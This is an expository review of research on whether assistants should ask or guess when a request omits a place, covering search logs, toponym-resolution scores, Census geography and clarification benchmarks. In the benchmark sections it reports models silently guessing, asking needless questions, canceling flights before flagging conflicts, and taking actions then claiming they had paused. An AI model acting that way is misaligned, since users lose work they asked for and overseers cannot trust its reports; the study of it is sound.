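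Other people leave the place out because they expect the search engine to detect it. Yi and colleagues give the example of users who type "pizza". In 2009 they predicted that such queries would be much more common on phones, but they did not measure this. For *Understanding the Importance of Location, Time, and People in Mobile Local Search* (2011), Teevan, Karlson and colleagues surveyed 929 people at a large software company who searched on their phones. Respondents rated location as very important to their local searches, and the time and the people they were with also played a part. Employees of a software company are not typical phone users, and the survey relied on their memory of their searches rather than on records of what they typed.

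People also adjust to what they think a system can do. AOL's search engine had no special handling of places, so Gan and colleagues suspect that many users went to a map site first and entered the place there. Sanderson and Kohler found only about a hundred queries in a million that asked for something "near" or "surrounding" a place. They could not tell whether people had no need for such searches or assumed that search engines couldn't handle them. If people named places in the old logs partly because "pizza" alone got them nothing useful, omissions should become more common as assistants get better at filling in the place. The omission rate for one product may therefore not hold for another, or for the same product a year later.

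In other cases the user doesn't know that the place matters. *HammerBench* notes that tool designers tend to choose parameters that suit developers and may not make sense to users. Someone who asks whether they earn too much for a benefit may not know that the limit varies by area, so "Which county?" might puzzle them unless the assistant adds that the limit depends on the county.

The rest of the request gives some clue to the missing place. For queries that did name a city, Yi and colleagues measured the distance between that city and the location of the user's internet address. They called a type of query local if the median distance was 50 miles or less. Their examples of local queries include "pizza" and "dentist", while people who search for hotels or state maps often want somewhere else. By the same reasoning, a question about burning garden waste is probably about home. The location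 is harder to infer for a question about the weather, which could be about where the user is this afternoon or where they are going on Saturday.

### How people take being asked

The earlier examples set the inconvenience of a short question at 1 and measured everything else against it. To measure that inconvenience, someone would have to compare people who were asked "Which state?", including those who left without answering, with people who got an immediate reply. The evidence below is less direct than such a comparison.

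In *AGENT-CQ*, Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2026) cite earlier studies of search in which effective clarifying questions improved both users' satisfaction and the ranking of results. They also warn that systems which fill in fixed templates tend to produce generic questions, which could spoil the experience. Their review doesn't give the size of either effect. Still, it suggests that c can differ between questions of the same length, and that users may even welcome a question that clearly brings them closer to an answer.

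A generic question such as "Could you tell me more about what you're looking for?" leaves the user to work out what the assistant is missing. "Which state is your Washington County in?" takes one word to answer and shows that the assistant understood the rest. Siro and colleagues list clarity, specificity and usefulness among the qualities of a good question. "Which state?" can have all three, but it is a poor question if the user has already mentioned New York or only wanted to know what a flood watch is. Its brevity doesn't help much then, because the user can see that the assistant didn't need to ask.

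Their own experiments measure the benefit of questions better than the annoyance. A language model plays the user, with instructions to cooperate and a description of what the user wants, so the simulated user has an answer ready and no reason to lose patience. Under those conditions, questions written by language models led to better search results than questions written by people. The wording of a question evidently affects how useful the answer is, but these experiments don't measure how many real users would have given up.

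*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often leveled off or fell as the number of questions grew, while the burden on the user increased. It describes a model trained to ask about incomplete requests for software work, favoring questions that are relevant to the task and that the user can answer. The model's success rate was 36.8 percent, about the same as GPT-5's, but it asked an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. A software request can lack many details, whereas a location query often lacks just one, so a second question about the place is seldom worth asking unless the first answer left real doubt.

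*HammerBench* includes conversations in which the assistant asks for several details and the user supplies only one. In others, the user points to information elsewhere instead of giving it, for example by answering a question about the date with "The time mentioned in the FaceBook." A user could similarly answer "Which state?" with "the one my mother lives in". The team built these conversations to cover behavior it considers common, so they don't show how often it happens. But they are a reason to ask for the state on its own rather than together with the date and preferred units.

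The effort of answering a question should be weighed against what people do when they aren't asked. Gan and colleagues cite a study of search logs in which 12.7 percent of rewritten queries added a geographic term. The original queries probably depended on a place too, so these users had to look at unhelpful results and then retype the query. Answering a question with one word would have been quicker. But the 12.7 percent leaves out people who didn't notice a problem or didn't try again. A question also takes time from users whose first results would have been right, and who would have had no need to rewrite anything.

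One would expect nearly everyone to know which state they mean, and so to be able to answer if asked. This fits what Gan and colleagues saw when they read through the searches of users who had each made at least 200 geographic queries. People looking for local information usually seemed sure of the place names. When they changed a query, they were more likely to change the other words than the place, and the state stayed very consistent within a search session. Those who did change the place were mostly searching for somewhere away from their likely home. These are impressions without counts, and they come from people who made more than two geographic searches a day.

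The robot study's rates of useless and wrong answers therefore look too high for "Which state?". With those rates, and a guess that is right 80 percent of the time, asking had an expected loss of 9 when a wrong place counted as a loss of 100. If instead 1 percent of users give a useless answer and none give a wrong one, the assistant falls back on its guess 1 percent of the time. The guess has an expected loss of 20, so asking has an expected loss of 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.2, well below the 2.27 for a stated assumption. For "Which county?" the study's rates may be closer to the truth.

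Individual users searched the same areas so often that Gan and colleagues thought one could easily infer many of their hometowns. One answer can therefore serve several requests, which reduces the burden of asking per request. Suppose the request is minor, so that a wrong guess is only twice as bad as a question (L = 2), and guesses are right 80 percent of the time. For one request, guessing has an expected loss of 0.4 and asking has a loss of 1, so the assistant should guess. But if the user makes five such requests about the same place, and a wrong guess stays wrong throughout, the expected loss from guessing is 2, while asking once still has a loss of 1. Asking is already better with three requests.

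Asking for the place once is enough only if the assistant stores the answer and the user's later requests are about the same place. In the AOL logs, words such as "school" and "yoga" suggested that a user lived near the place they named, while "hotel" and "vacation" suggested that they lived somewhere else. An assistant that has stored "New York" can use it for a question about school closings, but may need to ask again when the user wants a hotel.

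## How often a place name is ambiguous, and how often a guess is right

Even when a user names a place, the assistant may have to choose among several places with that name. The number depends on the gazetteer. The one used in *Geocoding multilingual texts*, which describes an early system for putting place names on a map, has 15 cities named Paris and 32 named Washington. *A Coherent Unsupervised Model for Toponym Resolution* (Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2018) reports that GeoNames, a much larger database that volunteers help to build, has 97 entries for Paris and 113 for Washington.

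Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026) counted shared names across a whole gazetteer in *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* They took countries and two levels of subdivisions from GADM, a public database of administrative boundaries, and added continents and seas. Of the 51,249 entries, 8,745 (17.1 percent) share their name with another entry. Of the 3,200 US entries, 1,779 (55.6 percent) share their name with another US entry. None of the other nine countries in their table exceeds 21 percent.

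They label the lowest level "city", but warn that in France it is a department and in Australia a local government area. In the United States it is almost certainly the county, since the country has a little over 3,100 counties and adding the states brings the total to about 3,200. The 55.6 percent therefore applies mostly to county names, so it is relevant to any tool that requires a county. It leaves out towns such as the many Springfields, which are below the cutoff.

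The sample also counts each county once, whether it is Los Angeles County, with nearly ten million people, or a rural county with a few thousand. People mostly ask about large places, so the share of requests about US counties that are ambiguous could be very different from half. A bigger gazetteer wouldn't help, because it would also count names like Boston as ambiguous, even though Boston almost always means the same city. The useful measure is how often requests that contain a name refer to each place that has it.

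### Rules for choosing, and their scores

The simplest rule is to choose the place with the largest population among those that share the name. A variant ranks places by importance instead. *Geocoding multilingual texts* gives a capital or main city a weight of 80, a small city 20 and a village 10, so "Paris" means the city in France unless other clues point to the one in Texas.

Another approach is to choose locations that fit with the other places in the text. Kamalloo and Rafiei note that Edmonton could be any of six places, but a mention of Alberta nearby points to the Canadian city. Other place names can help even when the text doesn't mention the area that contains them. If an article names Toronto, London and Kingston, the population rule puts them in Canada, England and Jamaica, although a human reader would guess that all three are in Ontario. Kamalloo and Rafiei therefore have a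 second method, which finds the smallest set of parent areas that accounts for all the names. This method can wrongly put London, Aberdeen and Edinburgh in Canada, because all three have namesakes there. If a text mentions only Georgia and Turkey, they could be two countries or two towns in Texas, and the method has to choose by population.

A nearest-place rule needs a point to measure from, such as a newspaper's home town or a phone's location. *How can voting mechanisms improve the robustness and generalizability of toponym disambiguation?* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that use such clues, including one that considers where a Twitter user lives. But its comparison of methods on 12 test sets doesn't include a rule that simply picks the place nearest the reader, so it gives no accuracy figure for one.

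The table shows some of their results. An answer counts as correct if it is within 161 kilometers (100 miles) of the right place.

| Method | LGL (US local news) | TR-News (local and global news) | GeoVirus (news about epidemics) | WikToR (Wikipedia articles with ambiguous titles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest population | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| Fewest parent areas | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
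| Both of Kamalloo and Rafiei's methods combined | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| GENRE, a language model trained on Wikipedia | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

The population rule does well on news about epidemics and badly on WikToR, a set of encyclopedia articles chosen for their ambiguous titles. Encyclopedia articles usually include a town's county or state, which probably explains why the rule based on parent areas does so much better on WikToR.

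In a test more recent than GENRE (2021), Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues (*Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response*, 2025) gave a language model the passage around each of 969 place names in 47 humanitarian documents and let it search GeoNames before choosing an entry. Of the entries it chose, 88 percent were exactly right, compared with 69 percent for a rule-based system. But the model did not find an entry for every name, and its correct entries covered only 79 percent of the places it should have found.

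Models can locate places more accurately than specialists when given a detailed description. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (2025), OpenAI's o3 placed old land grants with an average error of 23 kilometers, compared with 71 kilometers for a human analyst. Today's assistants run on stronger models than any of these, so they would probably score higher on the same texts. But even a stronger model can't work out the state from a request that contains no clue to it.

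### Why local news is hard

Local newspapers, like local users, may not specify which place they mean. Kamalloo and Rafiei observe that publishers with a local audience typically leave out the detail that would identify a place to outsiders.

In *Improving Toponym Resolution with Better Candidate Generation, Transformer-based Reranking, and Two-Stage Resolution*, Zhang and Bethard (2023) measured how much the surrounding text helps. They counted an answer as correct only if it was the exact GeoNames entry.

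| Information the system uses | LGL (US local news) | TR-News (local and global news) |
|---|---|---|
| The name, with matches sorted by population | 0.606 | 0.716 |
| The name alone, after training on other articles from the same collection | 0.761 | 0.798 |
| The name and other places in the article, after the same training | 0.807 | 0.918 |

Context adds 12 percentage points on TR-News but fewer than 5 on local news, where the articles have less of it to offer.

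One of their examples resembles the flood question in earlier sections. A Minnesota State Patrol notice warns drivers about flooding in "Becker, Clay, and Douglas". Ranking the candidates by population picks Clay County, Missouri, but their system finds the right county once it takes account of the word "Minnesota". In another article, "New London" is a town of 1,882 people. The context moves it from fourth to second among the candidates, but the system still picks a larger New London.

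The populations of the four Clay Counties in their example also give a rough idea of p, the probability that a guess is right, when there is no context. Clay County has about 222,000 people in Missouri, 191,000 in Florida, 59,000 in Minnesota and 27,000 in Indiana. If people ask about each county in proportion to its population, the Missouri county gets 45 percent of the requests. The true figure is lower because other states also have a Clay County.

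Choosing the place with the largest population is much safer for some names than for others. *Beyond the Surface* (Katz, Gonen and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to find the location of news stories for Taboola, a company that recommends articles on news sites. One story, from a newspaper in Raleigh, North Carolina, reported that a man's body was found in Henderson. ChatGPT, given the headline and first paragraph, correctly chose Henderson, North Carolina, which has about 14,000 people. When the team added facts from Wikidata, a public database, the model changed its answer to Henderson, Nevada, because the lookup had picked the Henderson with the largest population, about 330,000.

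On those numbers, and counting only these two towns, Nevada would be the right guess for 96 percent of requests that say just "Henderson". That guess was wrong here because the story came from Raleigh. A user's location can change the odds a lot. Suppose being near Raleigh multiplies the odds that a user means the North Carolina town by 50. The probability of North Carolina then rises from 4 percent to 68 percent. The 50 is invented, but an operator could estimate the real number from past requests.

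The added facts helped in other cases. ChatGPT alone placed a story about a shooting near the border of "Charlotte/Sarasota County" in Charlotte, North Carolina, but moved it to Florida when told that Sarasota County is there. Overall, the lookup raised the share of local stories found from 78.6 to 81.5 percent. That comparison favors the lookup, because the team tried it only on the 913 stories that ChatGPT alone had classified wrongly, so it could not turn a correct classification into a wrong one.

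Katz and colleagues describe ambiguity as rare. They flagged cases where the model placed the same city name in different states, which made up 3.1 percent of its output. This figure is closer to a share of requests than the gazetteer figures are, because it counts a name each time it comes up. But it relies on the model's own answers, so it would miss a name that the model always put in the same wrong state. The model was also a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which is much less capable than current models.

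### The right name at the wrong level

The model in that study also labeled counties as states. Katz and colleagues attribute this to their output format, which had fields for city, state and country but none for county.

Sorting by population can also cause a level mismatch, where the tool picks a different kind of place from the one named. In an article about Los Angeles police officers, Zhang and Bethard's population sorting picked Los Angeles County, which has more people than the city. Language models make similar errors. Cafferata and colleagues' model resolved "Dar-fur" to North Darfur, which is only part of the region.

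Scoring by distance misses many of these errors because a city and its county are close together. Even a system that confused Washington County, New York, with Washington County, Vermont, would be marked correct under the 161-kilometer rule, because their centers are only about 125 kilometers apart. The exact-entry scores are the better guide for someone asking about a flood warning or a benefit.

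Every request to the US Census Bureau's public data service must state the geographic level. `for=state:36` means New York State (20.2 million people in the 2020 census), `for=place:51000&in=state:36` means New York City (8.8 million), and `for=county:061&in=state:36` means New York County, which is Manhattan (1.7 million). A user who asks for the population of New York could mean any of them, though few people would use the name for Manhattan alone. A gazetteer can list all three but can't show which one the user means. The assistant can avoid asking by giving the figures for both the city and the state.

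If the user writes "New York City", the geographic level is clear and the service has figures for it. The assistant should request the city's figure instead of converting the city to its five counties. Adding up the counties' populations would give the right total, but the city's median income can't be calculated from the counties' medians.

The Census Bureau uses *place* for a city, village or similar settlement. A place lies within one state but can cross county lines. Most of Portland, Oregon, is in Multnomah County, but small parts are in Washington and Clackamas counties. If a benefit has a different income limit in each county, "Portland, Oregon" doesn't determine which limit applies, even though the name is unambiguous. Some cities aren't in any county. Baltimore is separate from Baltimore County, and the Census Bureau treats it as the equivalent of a county, so a tool that takes counties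 will accept either Baltimore or Baltimore County.

ZIP codes fit counties even less well, because the Postal Service designs them for delivering mail. The Census Bureau approximates them with *ZIP Code Tabulation Areas*, which can also cross county lines. Its data service accepts these areas as a separate geographic level, so the assistant can look up median income in a ZIP code without knowing the county, but it needs the county to answer a question about county rules. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development publishes a table that gives the share of each ZIP code's residential addresses in each county. If 85 percent are in one county, p is about 0.85 for a user asking about home, and the assistant can weigh that against the burden of asking a question.

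| What the user gives | What the tool needs | What a lookup can do | Whether the user must settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fort Edward, New York" | County | Find Washington County | No |
| "New York City" | Any level with published figures | Choose the city level | No |
| "New York" | State, city or county | List all three | Yes, unless the reply covers the likely ones |
| "Portland, Oregon" | County | List three counties | Yes, if the answer differs between them |
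| ZIP code within one county | County | Find the county | No |
| ZIP code across two counties | County | Give each county's share of addresses | Yes, if the answer differs between them |
| "Washington County" | County and state | List the states that have one | Yes, unless context points to one |

In the ZIP code case, the assistant can ask for the county, and a user who doesn't know it can give a street address, which the Census Bureau's geocoder will match to a county. A street address is more personal information than most requests need, so asking for one makes sense only when the answer depends on the county.

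Asking doesn't help when the user has named the place clearly but the service has no current data for it. In its newer releases, the Census Bureau reports figures for nine planning regions in Connecticut instead of the state's eight counties, so the service has no current median income for Fairfield County. If a user asks for the latest figure, the assistant can offer an older one or the figures for the regions that now cover the area, and should say which it has used.

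### From these scores to p

The local news scores can serve as rough estimates of p. At 0.606, guessing silently is better than asking only if a wrong place is less than about 2.5 times as bad as an extra question. The limit rises to 4.2 times at 0.761 and 5.2 times at 0.807. By that measure, an assistant could guess the place when a user is choosing a jacket, but not when the user is asking about a flood.

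These averages include names that only one place has, which an assistant can resolve with a gazetteer instead of asking. For the remaining names, the average p is lower, and p varies from name to name. Based on the population figures above, a silent guess about Henderson is better than a question unless using the wrong place is more than about 25 times as bad as asking. For Clay County, that threshold is below 2. An assistant that used one average for both would ask too often about Henderson and not often enough about Clay County.

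The bigger difficulty is that all these tests use documents, which can contain other clues to the place. Even the Raleigh story mentioned a sheriff and a suspected lynching, which may have steered ChatGPT toward the South. A request like "Any flood warnings in Henderson?" contains no such clues. *DisasterTD* (2026) comes closer to testing a bare name, because it gave models images of disasters with place names visible in them. When an image showed a single ambiguous name, the models located 29.7 percent of the images correctly. That figure is probably too low for towns, because many of the names belonged to chain restaurants or common venues, which fit far more locations than a town's name does.

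Zhang and Bethard also tested their system on the name alone, which seems a better match for a short request. That system had trained on other articles from the same collection, so it could have learned which places those newspapers tend to write about. An assistant would need similar information, such as a record of which Clay County its users meant, before an operator could expect 0.76 instead of 0.61.

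An assistant may also have information that the documents lack, such as the user's location or an earlier message that names the state. That could raise p above any of these scores, or lower it below them if the user is asking about somewhere else. When the user names no place, the scores don't apply because there is no name to look up, and p depends entirely on what the assistant knows about the user.

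## Tests of whether models ask when a detail is missing

An operator who knows how likely a guess is to be right can judge when a model should ask, but needs tests to find out whether it does. Several research groups have run such tests by removing details from requests and recording what models do. The tests cover missing details of every kind, and none reports a separate score for places.

### One task, with and without the detail

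A test that contains only incomplete requests can't distinguish a model that asks only when it needs to from one that always asks, since both would get full marks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, avoid this with a *paired test*. Each of their 263 pairs has two versions of one task that differ in a single respect. In one version the model has everything it needs and should act, while in the other it should stop and either ask the user or decline to continue.

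The tasks run in 42 sandboxes, which are simulated services such as a flight-booking system or an online shop, where a model can delete files or send emails without affecting anyone. In one pair of requests, the complete version is to find the boarding pass email for booking STN-48291 and save the attached ticket. The incomplete version leaves out the booking code. The inbox holds several emails that would fit, so a model that saves one of the tickets without asking has guessed.

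The pairs cover eight reasons to stop, two of which are relevant to location queries. In 39 pairs the request lacks a detail, as in the boarding pass example. In 30 pairs it asks for an ambiguous action, such as to "finalize" a draft email, which could mean saving it or sending it. An ambiguous place name is more like a missing detail than an ambiguous action, because someone who asks about flood warnings in Washington County has made clear what they want done but has not given the state that the tool needs.

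Scoring combines two checks. Software searches the model's tool calls for the action the task is about, such as saving the ticket. A second language model, GPT-5.4, reads the final reply and judges whether the tested model stopped. On a complete task, the tested model must take the action, and its reply must not indicate that it stopped. On an incomplete task, it must not take the action, and its reply must ask for the detail or explain why it can't continue. When a task only asks for information, such as the weather, there is no action to check, so the score depends only on the reply. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of human raters on 97.1 percent of the 277 replies that people also labeled.

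A model's *paired accuracy* is the share of pairs in which it passes both the complete and the incomplete version of the task. A model that always asks fails every complete task, and one that always acts fails every incomplete task, so both score zero. A model that asks at random with probability s, whatever the request, passes both versions with probability s(1 − s), which is at most 25 percent.

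The test ends when the model asks a question, because no user is there to answer. It measures whether the model notices that it should stop, but not whether it would use the reply well.

### Scores on missing and ambiguous details

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, the newest from spring 2026. The table shows the results for seven of them and the averages for all 17.

| Model (year of release) | Missing detail, both versions passed | Ambiguous action, both versions passed | All tasks where it should act | All tasks where it should stop |
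|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 69.4% | 33.3% | 90.5% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 60.5% | 33.3% | 87.4% | 61.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 55.3% | 50.0% | 76.5% | 79.0% |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 49.1% | 53.3% | 82.5% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 43.8% | 19.2% | 82.1% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 41.3% | 40.0% | 74.6% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 34.2% | 28.1% | 91.7% | 43.6% |
| Average of 17 models | 51.0% | 38.9% | 80.6% | 59.1% |

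The table includes the highest and lowest scores in both categories. With only 39 missing-detail pairs, each pair is worth more than two percentage points, and a score of 50 or 60 percent has a margin of error of about 15 points. The gap between the two Gemini models is too wide to be luck, but many of the models between them could rank differently on another set of tasks.

Liu and colleagues also report how often each model stopped correctly when the detail was missing, counting only pairs whose complete version it had passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 76.1 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 36.9 percent. Dividing each model's paired accuracy by this figure shows that they passed about 91 and 93 percent of the complete versions, respectively. Nearly all of the difference in their paired accuracy therefore comes from what they did when the detail was missing.

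A model can also fail a pair without guessing. The same division gives GPT-5 only 68 percent on the complete versions, so it failed almost a third of the pairs on requests that lacked nothing. It may have asked a needless question in some of those and failed to do the task in others.

Newer models improved unevenly. In OpenAI's GPT-5 series, paired accuracy on missing details rose from 41.3 percent for GPT-5 to 60.5 percent for GPT-5.5. On ambiguous actions, it rose from 40.0 percent to 50.0 percent for GPT-5.4, then fell to 33.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Across the benchmark, a model that completed the full version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop correctly on the other version (the average correlation was −0.10), so greater strength alone is no reason to expect the stronger models released since to ask more questions.

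A model can also respond differently to the same request on different occasions, so a user might be asked for a missing booking code one day and get a guess the next. In three runs of the benchmark, GPT-5.5's outcome varied on 16.2 percent of the tasks where it should have stopped and 9.6 percent of those where it should have acted.

The software that runs the model also affects its scores, so operators can't assume that a published score will hold in their own products. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped correctly on 79.0 percent of tasks in Anthropic's own agent software. In a different program it stopped correctly on 92.2 percent, but its score on the tasks where it should act fell from 76.1 to 69.5 percent.

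### Telling the cases apart and being ready to act

On average, the models scored 80.6 percent at acting when they should and 59.1 percent at stopping when they should. Claude Opus 4.7 is the only one of the 17 that scored higher at stopping. A model with a low stopping score may be bad at telling which requests have a problem, or it may tell them apart well enough but stop only when the signs of a problem are strong.

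Liu and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of should-stop tasks on which the model stops, and F the share of should-act tasks on which it stops needlessly. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

measures how well the model tells the two kinds of task apart, and

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

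measures how much evidence it needs before it stops. A positive criterion means that it leans toward acting.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are almost equally good at distinguishing tasks where they should stop from tasks where they shouldn't, with sensitivity (d′) scores of 1.78 and 1.73. GPT-5.5 is less inclined to stop, with a criterion of 0.47 compared with 0.01 for Opus 4.7. These scores imply that GPT-5.5 stopped on about 66 percent of the tasks where it should have and 9 percent of those where it shouldn't have. For Opus 4.7, the figures are about 80 percent and 19 percent.

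Which of these is better for users depends on how many requests are incomplete. Suppose one request in ten is incomplete, the rates above apply, and every stop is a question that causes the user one unit of inconvenience. Out of 1,000 requests, a model like Opus 4.7 asks about roughly 14 more of the 100 incomplete ones, but it also asks roughly 90 more needless questions about the other 900. Its extra caution is worthwhile only if a guess on an incomplete request causes at least about 7.5 units of inconvenience on average. If half of all requests are incomplete, as in the benchmark, about 1.7 units is enough. A model tuned to do well on equal numbers of complete and incomplete tasks could therefore ask too often in a product where most requests are complete.

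### Actions that change something

The rule in the theory section implies that an assistant should ask more readily when a wrong guess would do more harm. Liu and colleagues tested whether models do this by comparing 131 pairs in which the user wants something changed, such as an email sent, with 132 in which the user only wants information. The models stopped correctly on 58.5 percent of the pairs involving a change and 61.8 percent of those involving only information. Judged by the replies alone, the rates were almost the same, at 63.0 and 62.0 percent, and seven of the 17 models stopped less often when the task would change something.

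Whether a task changes anything is only a rough guide to how much harm a wrong guess can do. Saving the wrong ticket to a folder is a small nuisance, but wrongly telling someone they are safe from a flood could do far more harm, even though it changes no files. The comparison suggests that a model won't become more careful with a benefit application just because submitting one has consequences, so a developer who wants that caution would have to build it in.

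Across all eight categories, the models stopped and said so in 59.9 percent of runs on the should-stop tasks. In 19.7 percent they went ahead as if nothing were wrong, which for a location query would be a silent guess. In 17.8 percent they held back the action but didn't tell the user about a problem. In the remaining 2.6 percent, the most misleading group, they took the action and then said they had refused or paused. In a related case, seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other, which is as useless as asking for the user's county after submitting the form.

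### Tests of older models

The *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) ranks models by how well they call tools. In one category of conversations, the user leaves out a value that a tool needs, and the model should ask for it instead of making one up. These conversations also involve other steps, so a model can fail for reasons unrelated to the missing value. The score in this category therefore means little without the score on the leaderboard's ordinary conversations.

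*Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2026) reports separate scores for ordinary conversations and for those with a missing value. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 61.0 percent on ordinary conversations and 35.5 percent when a value was missing. The May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 39.5 and 31.5 percent, and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 41.0 and 23.0 percent. GPT-4o did best in both categories, but its score was about 42 percent lower when a value was missing, compared with 20 percent lower for Gemini and about 44 percent lower for DeepSeek-V3. Here too, skill at completing tasks is only loosely related to skill at noticing a missing detail.

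Wang and colleagues, whose volunteers supplied the faulty requests described earlier, built a test called Noisy ToolBench around the faults they found. They took 200 flawless requests and introduced one of four faults by hand. For each faulty request, they also wrote the question the model should ask and the user's answer. If the model asked something close enough in meaning, a program replied with that answer; otherwise, the program replied that it couldn't provide more information. In a check on 50 cases, the automatic scoring was 90 percent accurate compared with human annotators.

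The table shows results for two of the faults, using a standard prompt that has the model reason step by step. The scores differ by multiples of 2 percentage points, which is consistent with 50 requests for each fault.

| Model (version or year) | Asked the right question, detail missing | Asked the right question, several possible meanings | Made the right tool call, detail missing |
|---|---|---|---|
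| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 74% | 20% | 36% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 74% | 72% | 48% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 52% | 18% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 44% | 24% | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) | 24% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | 22% | 22% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 10% | 2% | 22% |
| o3-mini (2025) | 0% | 0% | 16% |

Every request in this test is faulty, so the high scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may partly reflect a habit of asking questions regardless of the request. The low scores are stronger evidence, because they show models failing to ask when they should. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built for extended reasoning, asked least often.

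With this prompt, none of the eight models asked more often when a request had several possible meanings than when it was missing a detail, and three asked less than half as often. A shared place name also has several possible meanings, so models may ask about "Washington County" less often than about "my county", even though a wrong guess about a shared name is harder for the user to spot.

The last column gives a rough idea of how often a guess succeeds. o3-mini never asked the right question, so the 16 percent of calls it got right (8 out of 50) must have come from guessing or from clues in the rest of the request. If guesses succeed that rarely (p = 0.16), guessing beats asking only when a wrong answer is less than about 1.2 times as bad as a question. Asking the right question doesn't guarantee success. GPT-3.5 did so for about 74 percent of the requests with a missing detail, but it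 made the right call for only 36 percent and gave the right final answer for 22 percent.

### A test that begins with the weather in Pittsburgh

Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing a location query in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*. Their benchmark uses 906 free online tools, and they removed details by hand to make 599 incomplete requests. In their example, they delete the city from "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?", which leaves "What is the weather?" This request still points to the weather tool but lacks the location the tool needs. They don't report how many of the 599 requests lack a place.

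The team asked each model directly whether the request contained enough information and allowed it to answer yes, no or "I don't know". Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered no or "I don't know" for 42 percent of the incomplete requests. GPT-4o did so for 18 percent, and four open models for between 2 and 19 percent. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

GPT-4o also had what the team calls an unexpected success on 33 percent of the incomplete requests, meaning that it claimed to have enough information and then gave an answer that the grader accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 24 percent. The team's example is "How is the stock performance today?", which doesn't name a company. A model might answer with the S&P 500, the best-known index of US shares, and many people who ask that question probably do mean the market as a whole.

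"What is the weather?" has no such default, because no single city is where most users are. The grader, another copy of GPT-4o, had to decide whether the reply solved the user's query. Anyone who reads only that question could accept a forecast for New York without knowing that the user meant Pittsburgh. An unexpected success on such a request may therefore mean only that the model guessed a plausible city without saying so.

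In a second round, the models could ask a person questions by calling an extra tool. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 61 percent of the incomplete requests and GPT-4o on 58 percent. Claude went from solving 31 percent of these requests to 61 percent, and GPT-4o from 36 to 61 percent. When the requests were complete, Claude solved 67 percent and GPT-4o 68 percent, so being able to ask made up for most of the loss from the missing details.

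This second round also casts doubt on the models' answers about whether they had enough information, so their behavior on incomplete requests is better evidence. GPT-4o reported missing information in only 21 percent of the requests but called for help on 58 percent. On at least 37 percent, it must have answered that it had enough and then asked a person anyway.

### How far the results apply to places

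Apart from the Pittsburgh request, places appear in these tests mostly as illustrations. Wang and colleagues introduce their benchmark with a user who asks "How is today's weather" and gives no location. Liu and colleagues describe a pair in which the user asks where two peaks in their heart rate occurred. Nothing is missing from the request, but in the version where the model should stop, the GPS log puts the user in two incompatible places during the second peak. The model should report the conflict instead of choosing one. Liu and colleagues' benchmark also has a sandbox for weather alerts, but at most three of its 263 pairs use it.

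Models may do better with a missing place than with the average missing detail. The requests in Liu and colleagues' benchmark run to about 300 characters, and a missing booking code is easy to overlook in a request that long. The missing place is more obvious in "What's the weather?", and models have probably seen many conversations in which someone replies "Where are you?"

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A model can guess a city more plausibly than a booking code, and a guess of New York will return a valid forecast. A product may also supply the location from the user's device, so a model that doesn't ask could be behaving correctly. The tests don't show which effect is stronger. Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues have both published their data, so someone could score the requests that lack a place separately, though there may be too few for a precise result.

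### Why models guess

A model that guesses may have missed the gap, or it may have noticed and gone ahead anyway. Liu and colleagues could examine this for problems that appear only in the result of a tool call, such as two records that disagree. In 74 percent of the failures, the model had received the result that revealed the problem and carried on. They don't have a matching figure for missing details, where the problem is in the request from the start. If the same pattern holds there, making models more willing to act on gaps would help more than making them better at detecting gaps.

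Wang and colleagues attribute guessing to training. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, so when a tool call has a slot for a location, the natural continuation is a location. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model differently. It also can't be the full explanation, because every model in their table learned by predicting text, yet GPT-4 Turbo asked the right question for about 74 percent of the requests with a missing detail and o3-mini for almost none.

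The examples a model sees in later training may matter more. If nearly all of them show a user giving every detail and an assistant producing a finished call, the model gets little practice in asking. Crouse and colleagues provide some evidence on this from artificial conversations they generated to train small models to use tools. Some of these conversations contained errors, including requests with missing values that the assistant had to ask about. A model trained on 2,000 examples without the errors scored 19.0 percent on the Berkeley missing-value category, compared with 22.0 percent when the errors were included.

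That difference amounts to about six conversations, if the category has 200, as its scores suggest. The score on ordinary conversations fell by more, from 41.0 to 35.0 percent, and the omitted examples included failed tool calls as well as clarifying questions. So the result shows that the examples were useful, but not that they taught the model to ask. Another result fits the theory better. After training on the full set, the small model Granite 4.1 3B improved from 28.5 to 39.5 percent on ordinary conversations, while its missing-value score fell from 19.0 to 16.5 percent. But two other small models improved on both, so practice with tools doesn't always make a model worse at asking.

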